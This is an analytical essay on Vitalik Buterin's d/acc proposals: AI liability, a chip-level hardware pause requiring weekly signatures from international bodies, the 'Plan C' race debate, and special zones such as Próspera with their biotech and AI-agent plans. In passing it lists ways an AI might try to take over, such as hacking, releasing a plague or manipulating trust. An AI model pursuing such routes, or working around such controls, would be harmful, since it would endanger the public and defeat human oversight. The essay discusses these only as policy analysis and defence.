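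Buterin prefers to keep humans inside the system. Developers would build AI as a tool that responds to a person at each step, then connect it to people more closely through brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually let people upload their minds. An AI that works this way has fewer chances to pursue a plan of its own. But Buterin believes that in any competition, civilizations that let machines decide will outperform those that insist on human control. If he is right, slow human feedback is a handicap until the interfaces are very good, which would have to happen before someone builds a superintelligent AI without them.

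### Liability and a pause button for hardware

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said there would be time to build all these defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but if it is three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. He conceded that his 2023 essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals, and in January 2025 he proposed two rules.

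Buterin wanted to avoid rules that fit only current technology. SB-1047, a California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Legal liability for damage is more general because it applies regardless of how the system that caused the damage was built.

Buterin would start with liability for users, who decide what an AI does. This would favour tools that obey their users, which he called "mecha suits for the human mind", over AIs that act independently. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, though, so he would extend liability to the deployers who offer AI as a service and the developers who build it. Open-source models make this harder to enforce, but he expected the most powerful models to be closed. He also suggested making the owners of computers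 or laboratory equipment liable if an AI hijacks them to cause a disaster, which would give many people a reason to improve their security.

Buterin's main doubt was that liability does not reach militaries. He thought they were the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments normally exempt them from safety rules. He also warned that too much liability would scare away small innovators. Another difficulty is that nobody could sue after human extinction, the threat that worries him most. Mandatory insurance, which he had favoured for new zones in 2022, would at least make someone consider the cost beforehand.

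If liability were not enough, Buterin would turn to hardware. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, leaving between a tenth and a hundredth of it. It could work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign a permission to continue.
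3. The hardware runs only if it receives all three signatures.
4. If the bodies stop signing, all the hardware stops.

The signatures would be the same for every machine, so it would be practically impossible to keep one country's or one army's computers running while the rest were off. The system would burden developers very little until an emergency. Buterin also liked that weekly check-ins are annoying, since that would discourage anyone from extending them to laptops. He thought a year or two of serious emergency work could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

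He admitted that both proposals "have holes in them" and are "only temporary stopgaps". A laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The pause is also hard to reconcile with his dislike of central power. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could shut down nearly all of the world's large AI computers by refusing to sign. That is a great deal of power, though the power only to stop things is much less frightening than the power to direct them.

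The pause is meant to allow time to develop defences. Buterin reasoned that an AI trying to take over would have to hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other, and that cyber, biological and information defence would counter these methods respectively. This is more hopeful than his 2022 view that no defence would stop a superintelligent AI. He did not explain why such an AI would be limited to methods humans have already thought of.

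### The argument over Plan C

By late 2026 the objection about time had become more pressing, and Buterin was arguing about it with Scott Alexander, a blogger he has admired since he was a teenager. Alexander had written a post against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the advice that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave and warn the media and governments. Alexander wanted to leave room for what he called Plan C. Buterin replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), claiming only "medium confidence" in his views.

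As Buterin summarizes Plan C, companies that take safety seriously race as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one AI safe, then release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Buterin's moral objection draws on Alexander, who once called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks racing for a decisive lead is like violence in this respect, because anyone who is sure of being the good side can do it, and in most human conflicts both sides are sure. He therefore sees Plan C as functionally almost identical to cruder calls for America to dominate AI. In January 2025, he had already objected to Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win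 a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits.

He also doubts that the plan would work. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued that it depends on uncertain assumptions, including that people can align a powerful system and that the leader can stay in control under the pressure of a race. If several laboratories adopt the plan, they race one another, and each comes to see its rivals' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat.

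Alexander responded that Buterin had ignored his order of preference. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one, but he rejects surrendering unilaterally after negotiations fail, which he compares to deserting the Ukrainian army or giving up nuclear weapons while one's enemies keep theirs.

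Pace answers with the case of a Mexican government that discovers a drug cartel arming itself for a coup, and then a second militia planning to seize power first and restore democracy afterwards. He implies that the government should arrest both. The comparison works if there is still a government strong enough to do that, but Alexander is asking what to do if there isn't. Alexander's comparisons also have a weakness, because one more company racing towards superintelligence may well make human extinction more likely, while one more soldier in the Ukrainian army does not.

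Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who sides against Alexander, thinks the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and disagrees only with people who promote SURA mainly or exclusively. Buterin's hardware proposal is a kind of global pause, so he and Alexander disagree less about the best outcome than about what to do if it isn't achieved.

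Buterin proposes more d/acc for that situation. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes distributed defences, cryptographic checks, oversight across borders and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He thinks open weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people defensive tools. Open weights address his fear of concentrated power much better than his fear of superintelligence, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it.

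The essay also describes what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence is near and more opposed to open weights. His suggestion of a "transparent sandbox", which EconoTimes mentions only briefly, probably belongs to that part. The sandbox would physically split a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, among several jurisdictions, making it harder for any one organization to control the complete model.

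## Special zones for biotech and AI under the d/acc view

Buterin made his fullest case for special zones in *Let a thousand societies bloom*, the December 2025 essay in which he also reviewed Zuzalu's successors. He distinguishes zones, which experiment with rules, from tribes and hubs, which experiment with culture. As in his 2024 essay, he expects governments to grant exceptions to their laws much more readily than sovereignty. The 2025 essay mentions superintelligent AI only in passing and does not list what a zone should forbid. Readers therefore mostly have to infer what d/acc implies for a zone with a dangerous laboratory.

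### The case for small experiments

Buterin sees three schools of thought among people who want zones. Libertarians want a place, even a small and remote one, where they can peacefully live or build as they like. Developmentalists want to make a place richer with methods that already work, and tend to take Shenzhen as their model. Social technologists see government as a technology that people can improve by experiment. Buterin's examples, such as a parliament that voters choose through several layers of delegates, put him closest to the social technologists.

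A host country benefits because a zone can attract networks of people who work together, whereas tourism brings only individuals. Bhutan is building Gelephu Mindfulness City near its border with India partly for this reason. Its government told Buterin that it wanted to give Bhutanese better opportunities at home while risking the existing culture as little as possible.

Buterin also thinks zones are a safe outlet for radical ideas. If powerful people want to see their ideology in practice, he thinks the least dangerous thing they can do is build something small that others are free to join or ignore. They sacrifice a lot by giving up the advantages of a big city, and they soon find out whether the idea works. He fears a strategy he attributes to many in Silicon Valley's "Tech Right", which is to take over an existing government and apply ideas from five-hour podcasts directly to a whole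 country. He has noticed that people who start working on zones become less interested in takeovers.

This is plausible, but his evidence comes from people he knows. The American campaign for "freedom cities", new cities on federal land with lighter rules, suggests that the two strategies can also be combined. Bloomberg Law's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* describes supporters who want Congress to empower the federal government to create such cities, so they need influence in Washington to get their small experiments.

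### Insurance in place of regulation

Mandatory liability insurance, which Buterin also calls vouching, is the policy most relevant to risky technology. He favoured it for zones in 2022. Each activity must have an insurer with enough capital to pay any fines and compensate any victims.

The rule is meant to fix a problem with punishing people only after they cause harm. Some harms are so large that no penalty could match them, so the threat of punishment produces too little caution. If the only law about driving were that people who cause accidents go to jail, there would be too much drunk driving. An insurer has a reason to demand precautions in advance and to charge reckless customers more. Politicians require somebody to pay for harm but don't decide how to prevent it, so the rules can adapt to new inventions and are harder for established companies to capture.

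Buterin explained in 2024 that many businesses in Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, can choose to follow the law of a major existing country, or sometimes avoid such regulation entirely by buying liability insurance. In *Insurance to Assess Regulatory Risk in Prospera*, a forum post from around early 2023, a supporter admitted that the zone had no competitive insurance market yet and asked entrepreneurs to build one. By December 2025, the zone still had only one insurer, which it ran itself.

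That is a weak test so far. The theory depends on insurers that compete for customers and fear losing their own money, but an insurer run by the zone also wants the zone to grow, so it has a reason to approve projects that a private company would refuse. Próspera, where Buterin found about 100 residents, is also too small to reveal rare dangers. If it had 20 risky businesses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year, it could expect one disaster in 50 years, so a decade without one would prove little.

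### Biotech in Próspera

People have used Próspera's freedom mainly for medicine. *Cyber Secessionists* (Butler, 2025) describes Vitalia, the longevity pop-up there, as catering to American medical tourists who wanted to avoid FDA rules. Buterin noted that Hondurans ran at least one of the zone's medical businesses. In July 2026 the zone's parent company agreed to collaborate on biotechnology projects with a subsidiary of Germany's Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

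The partnership suggests that an established company takes Próspera seriously, but it is not evidence that any treatment works. There seem to be no published trial results showing that treatments offered in the zone are safe or beneficial. This is a serious weakness even from a libertarian perspective, because customers who travel for an experimental therapy cannot weigh the risks if nobody has measured them. Other doctors also learn very little from a clinic that only sells treatments, whereas a zone that ran trials faster and published the results could speed up medicine for everyone.

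### Próspera's legal position in late 2026

In 2022, Honduras's Congress revoked the legal framework for ZEDEs, the special zones that include Próspera. The Supreme Court declared the framework unconstitutional in September 2024, according to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). Próspera still operates. Its local government, Próspera ZEDE, responded to the ruling that five justices had dissented, that a retroactive ruling is void, and that a trade agreement with the United States guarantees its legal framework for 50 years.

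Próspera's investors are also claiming about $10.8 billion from Honduras at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body where foreign investors can bring claims against states. Honduras left ICSID in 2024. President Nasry Asfura, a conservative who took office in January 2026, signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). Honduras had ratified it by July. It still disputes the tribunal's jurisdiction, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026).

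The Honduran state has since treated Próspera as both a partner and a criminal project. On 17 July the economy secretary signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary, that recognizes the zone as a go-between for international investors. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) denounced the agreement as legitimizing something unconstitutional.

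Two months later, the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint accusing Colindres and Alberto Hernández Franks of treason and usurping public functions, after Hernández Franks took an oath as the zone's "civil prosecutor" (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). The attorney general argued that the court had ruled the zones' law void from the start, so no appointment under it was valid. Próspera responded by proposing talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

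That September, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still described the zones as "legally void". Próspera itself warns of legal instability, violence and expropriation. The uncertainty also undermines the insurance experiment, because an injured patient needs a court that can make the insurer pay.

### What people propose for AI

Próspera (2026) announced in its May newsletter that it was exploring a "sandbox" for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents could set up companies, pay taxes and gradually acquire more legal personality, meaning the ability to hold rights and duties in their own name.

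Letting AI agents own companies fits badly with d/acc. Buterin wants AI to remain a tool that people direct, and he prefers to place liability first on the user. If an agent owns the company, it may be unclear who the user is, and the company may have almost no money to compensate victims. It would help if the sandbox required insurance for every agent, but the zone's only known insurer is its own.

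Other proposals concern land and buildings. Pineda writes that Próspera will promote data centres, among other investments, at Satuyé in La Ceiba, on the Honduran mainland. In the United States, Donald Trump proposed freedom cities while campaigning in 2023, and Bloomberg Law has seen draft legislation for them. Supporters have varied ideas for these cities, including housing large numbers of people and trying new forms of government without environmental limits. Faster permits would make data centres easier to build but would not change any rules about the AI inside them.

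None of these is clearly a plan to train frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, under lighter safety rules. But a zone with available land, fast permits and its own law would be an obvious place to try this.

### Three projects compared

The following comparison, which is illustrative and not Buterin's own, applies his 2022 consent test and his insurance rule to three projects that a zone might host.

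| Project | Who bears the risk | Did they consent? | Could an insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-therapy trial on adults | Mainly the volunteers | Yes, if they are well informed | Usually |
| Laboratory making a pathogen more transmissible | Staff, neighbours and potentially everyone | Only the staff | Not for a pandemic |
| Data centre training frontier AI | Potentially everyone | No | For ordinary damage, not for a catastrophe |

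Suppose an insurer with $200 million covers a gene-therapy trial with 20 volunteers. If the worst outcome costs $5 million per volunteer, the insurer can pay the full $100 million. It would lose half its capital, so it has a strong reason to examine the trial closely beforehand.

Suppose the insurer covers the laboratory or the data centre, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected damage is $100 million. But the insurer cannot lose more than the $200 million it has, so it expects to pay only $200,000, or 0.2% of the expected damage. It could profitably sell the policy for slightly more than $200,000, and people who never agreed to the project would bear the other 99.8%.

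This percentage doesn't depend on the disaster's probability. Whenever the damage exceeds the insurer's capital, the share the insurer expects to pay is its capital divided by the damage, so for a $1 trillion disaster the share falls to 0.02%. The insurer also has little reason to pay for safety. Precautions that made the $100 billion disaster ten times less likely would reduce expected damage by $90 million but reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $180,000.

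Buterin requires the insurer to have "enough capital", but the rule's effect depends on what this means. If it means enough to pay for the worst case, the insurer needs $100 billion, and the rule is close to a ban. If it means enough to pay the expected damage, $200 million looks generous, and the rule permits the project at a tiny fraction of its real cost. A zone that earns money from new businesses should not be the one to choose between these definitions. No amount of capital would help if the disaster were human extinction.

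A data centre is harder to judge than a laboratory that makes pathogens more transmissible. The laboratory's work is dangerous by design, whereas the data centre might train a reckless superintelligence or run a modest model that helps researchers develop vaccines. A sensible d/acc rule would depend on what the computers are used for. The same reasoning would favour zones for some biotech, such as quick trials of the nasal vaccines Buterin wants for the next pandemic. In those trials, volunteers take most of the risk and the benefits spread far beyond the zone.

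### Does a small zone mean a small risk?

Buterin doesn't worry more about zones mainly because he thinks business and politics are most frightening at scale, and "zones are the opposite of scale". He argues, for example, that the protesters who occupied a few blocks of Seattle in 2020, known as CHAZ, did far less harm than they would have done in charge of a whole city. He counts reckless work on superintelligent AI among the dangers of scale. He thinks anyone will eventually be able to build it, but he expects the global centres of power to do so long before everyone else.

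This argument is strong when the risk is bad government, because a foolish tax or a tyrannical founder mostly hurts people inside the zone, and they can leave. It fails for a pathogen, which multiplies after it escapes, so a leak from a village is as dangerous as a leak from a capital with the same air connections. It also fails for a trained AI model, because its weights are a file that someone can copy to thousands of computers elsewhere.

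A zone with few residents can also host a great deal of computing power. A leading AI company could build its largest data centre in one, combining the company's scale with the zone's lighter rules. Buterin's prediction treats zones and the major powers as competitors, but in this case the major powers could reach superintelligence first and do so inside a zone.

Even if they do it at home, their lead may be short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and less than $5 in three, and an ability a thousand times too expensive for a small group would become affordable in under three years. The estimate covers the cost of using AI, and training costs may fall at a different rate. But the trend makes "long before everyone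 else" much less reassuring. Buterin may well be right about who is most likely to cause the first AI disaster, but a zone could still cause a later one.

The hardware pause Buterin proposed in January 2025 would address part of this problem, because it would apply to any zone that bought the same industrial hardware as everyone else, whatever the zone's own laws. It would not cover older machines without the secure chip, hardware from manufacturers that refused to take part, or models that already run on consumer devices. A zone that advertised light regulation might attract owners of such machines, and every country that hosts a zone would need to control what hardware enters it. The pause would also do nothing about biological laboratories.

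### Billionaire havens and neo-colonialism

Critics also object to zones that host nothing dangerous. Pineda calls Próspera a small enclave state that gives privileges to a minority of very rich investors while millions of Hondurans wait for hospitals, schools and clean water. He says the data centres at Satuyé would occupy Indigenous land without prior consultation and create conflict with the Garífuna people. Indigenous leaders in the La Mosquitia region made a similar complaint about a proposed "tech park", according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026).

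The zones' history partly supports the charge of neo-colonialism. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which strongly opposes them, recounts that the Supreme Court struck down an earlier charter-city law in October 2012. That December, Congress removed four judges who had opposed the law, and in January 2013 it changed the constitution to allow the present zones. Residents of Próspera chose to live under its rules, but Hondurans in general had much less say in whether it should exist.

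Buterin replies that Próspera pays 12% of its tax revenue to Honduras and has banned itself from expropriating anyone's land. During his visit he found a Honduran on the core leadership team and many more in the community. He also argues that zones can strengthen a country's sovereignty, because talented people can work on frontier technology at home instead of leaving for a company abroad. But he thinks zones should do more to find out what local people want before there is a backlash. In *What is Próspera?*, Próspera describes itself as a public body under Honduran jurisdiction, similar to a municipality, though the Supreme Court's ruling has made that answer less convincing.

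The arbitration is the most awkward fact for Buterin's argument about scale, because it shows that even a tiny zone can expose its host country to an enormous cost. A zone where he found about 100 residents has led to a claim of $10.8 billion, or roughly $1,000 for every Honduran. Supporters of investor arbitration say that companies are only enforcing rights that treaties gave them. In Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*, the legal researcher Ladan Mehranvar says the case is one of a few so egregious that they could bring down the whole system.

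### The advocates' case against limits

Zone advocates mostly argue with the Honduran government, not with d/acc, but their arguments would apply to d/acc's limits too. They think investors need rules that will survive the next election, and that a host with the power to ban whatever it considers too dangerous could use it to ban anything it dislikes. Pacific Research Institute's *Free cities in Honduras under attack by left-wing regime* calls the 50-year guarantee the "glimmer of hope". Massimo Mazzone, who owns another Honduran zone and invested in Vitalia, put it more bluntly: "Let us work, or shut us down and face international consequences." Foreign Policy In Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities* quotes this as a threat.

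They also prefer insurance to bans, because an insurer can price the risk of each business separately, whereas a ban on a whole category stops careful and careless businesses alike. Buterin agrees with much of this. He thinks countries should not be able to suddenly abandon everyone in a zone when the political mood changes. As a compromise, he proposes defining some privileges as numbers that each new government could raise or lower moderately.

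A 50-year guarantee of stable rules would work well for a tax rate, but not for a laboratory that turned out to be making a pandemic virus, because the host would need to stop that work the same day. Nor does it suit AI, whose abilities change so much in a year that nobody can write sensible rules for 2076. A host could promise stability on taxes and property while keeping full power over activities that endanger outsiders. It would have to put this in the original agreement, because adding it later is the kind of change that investors sue over.
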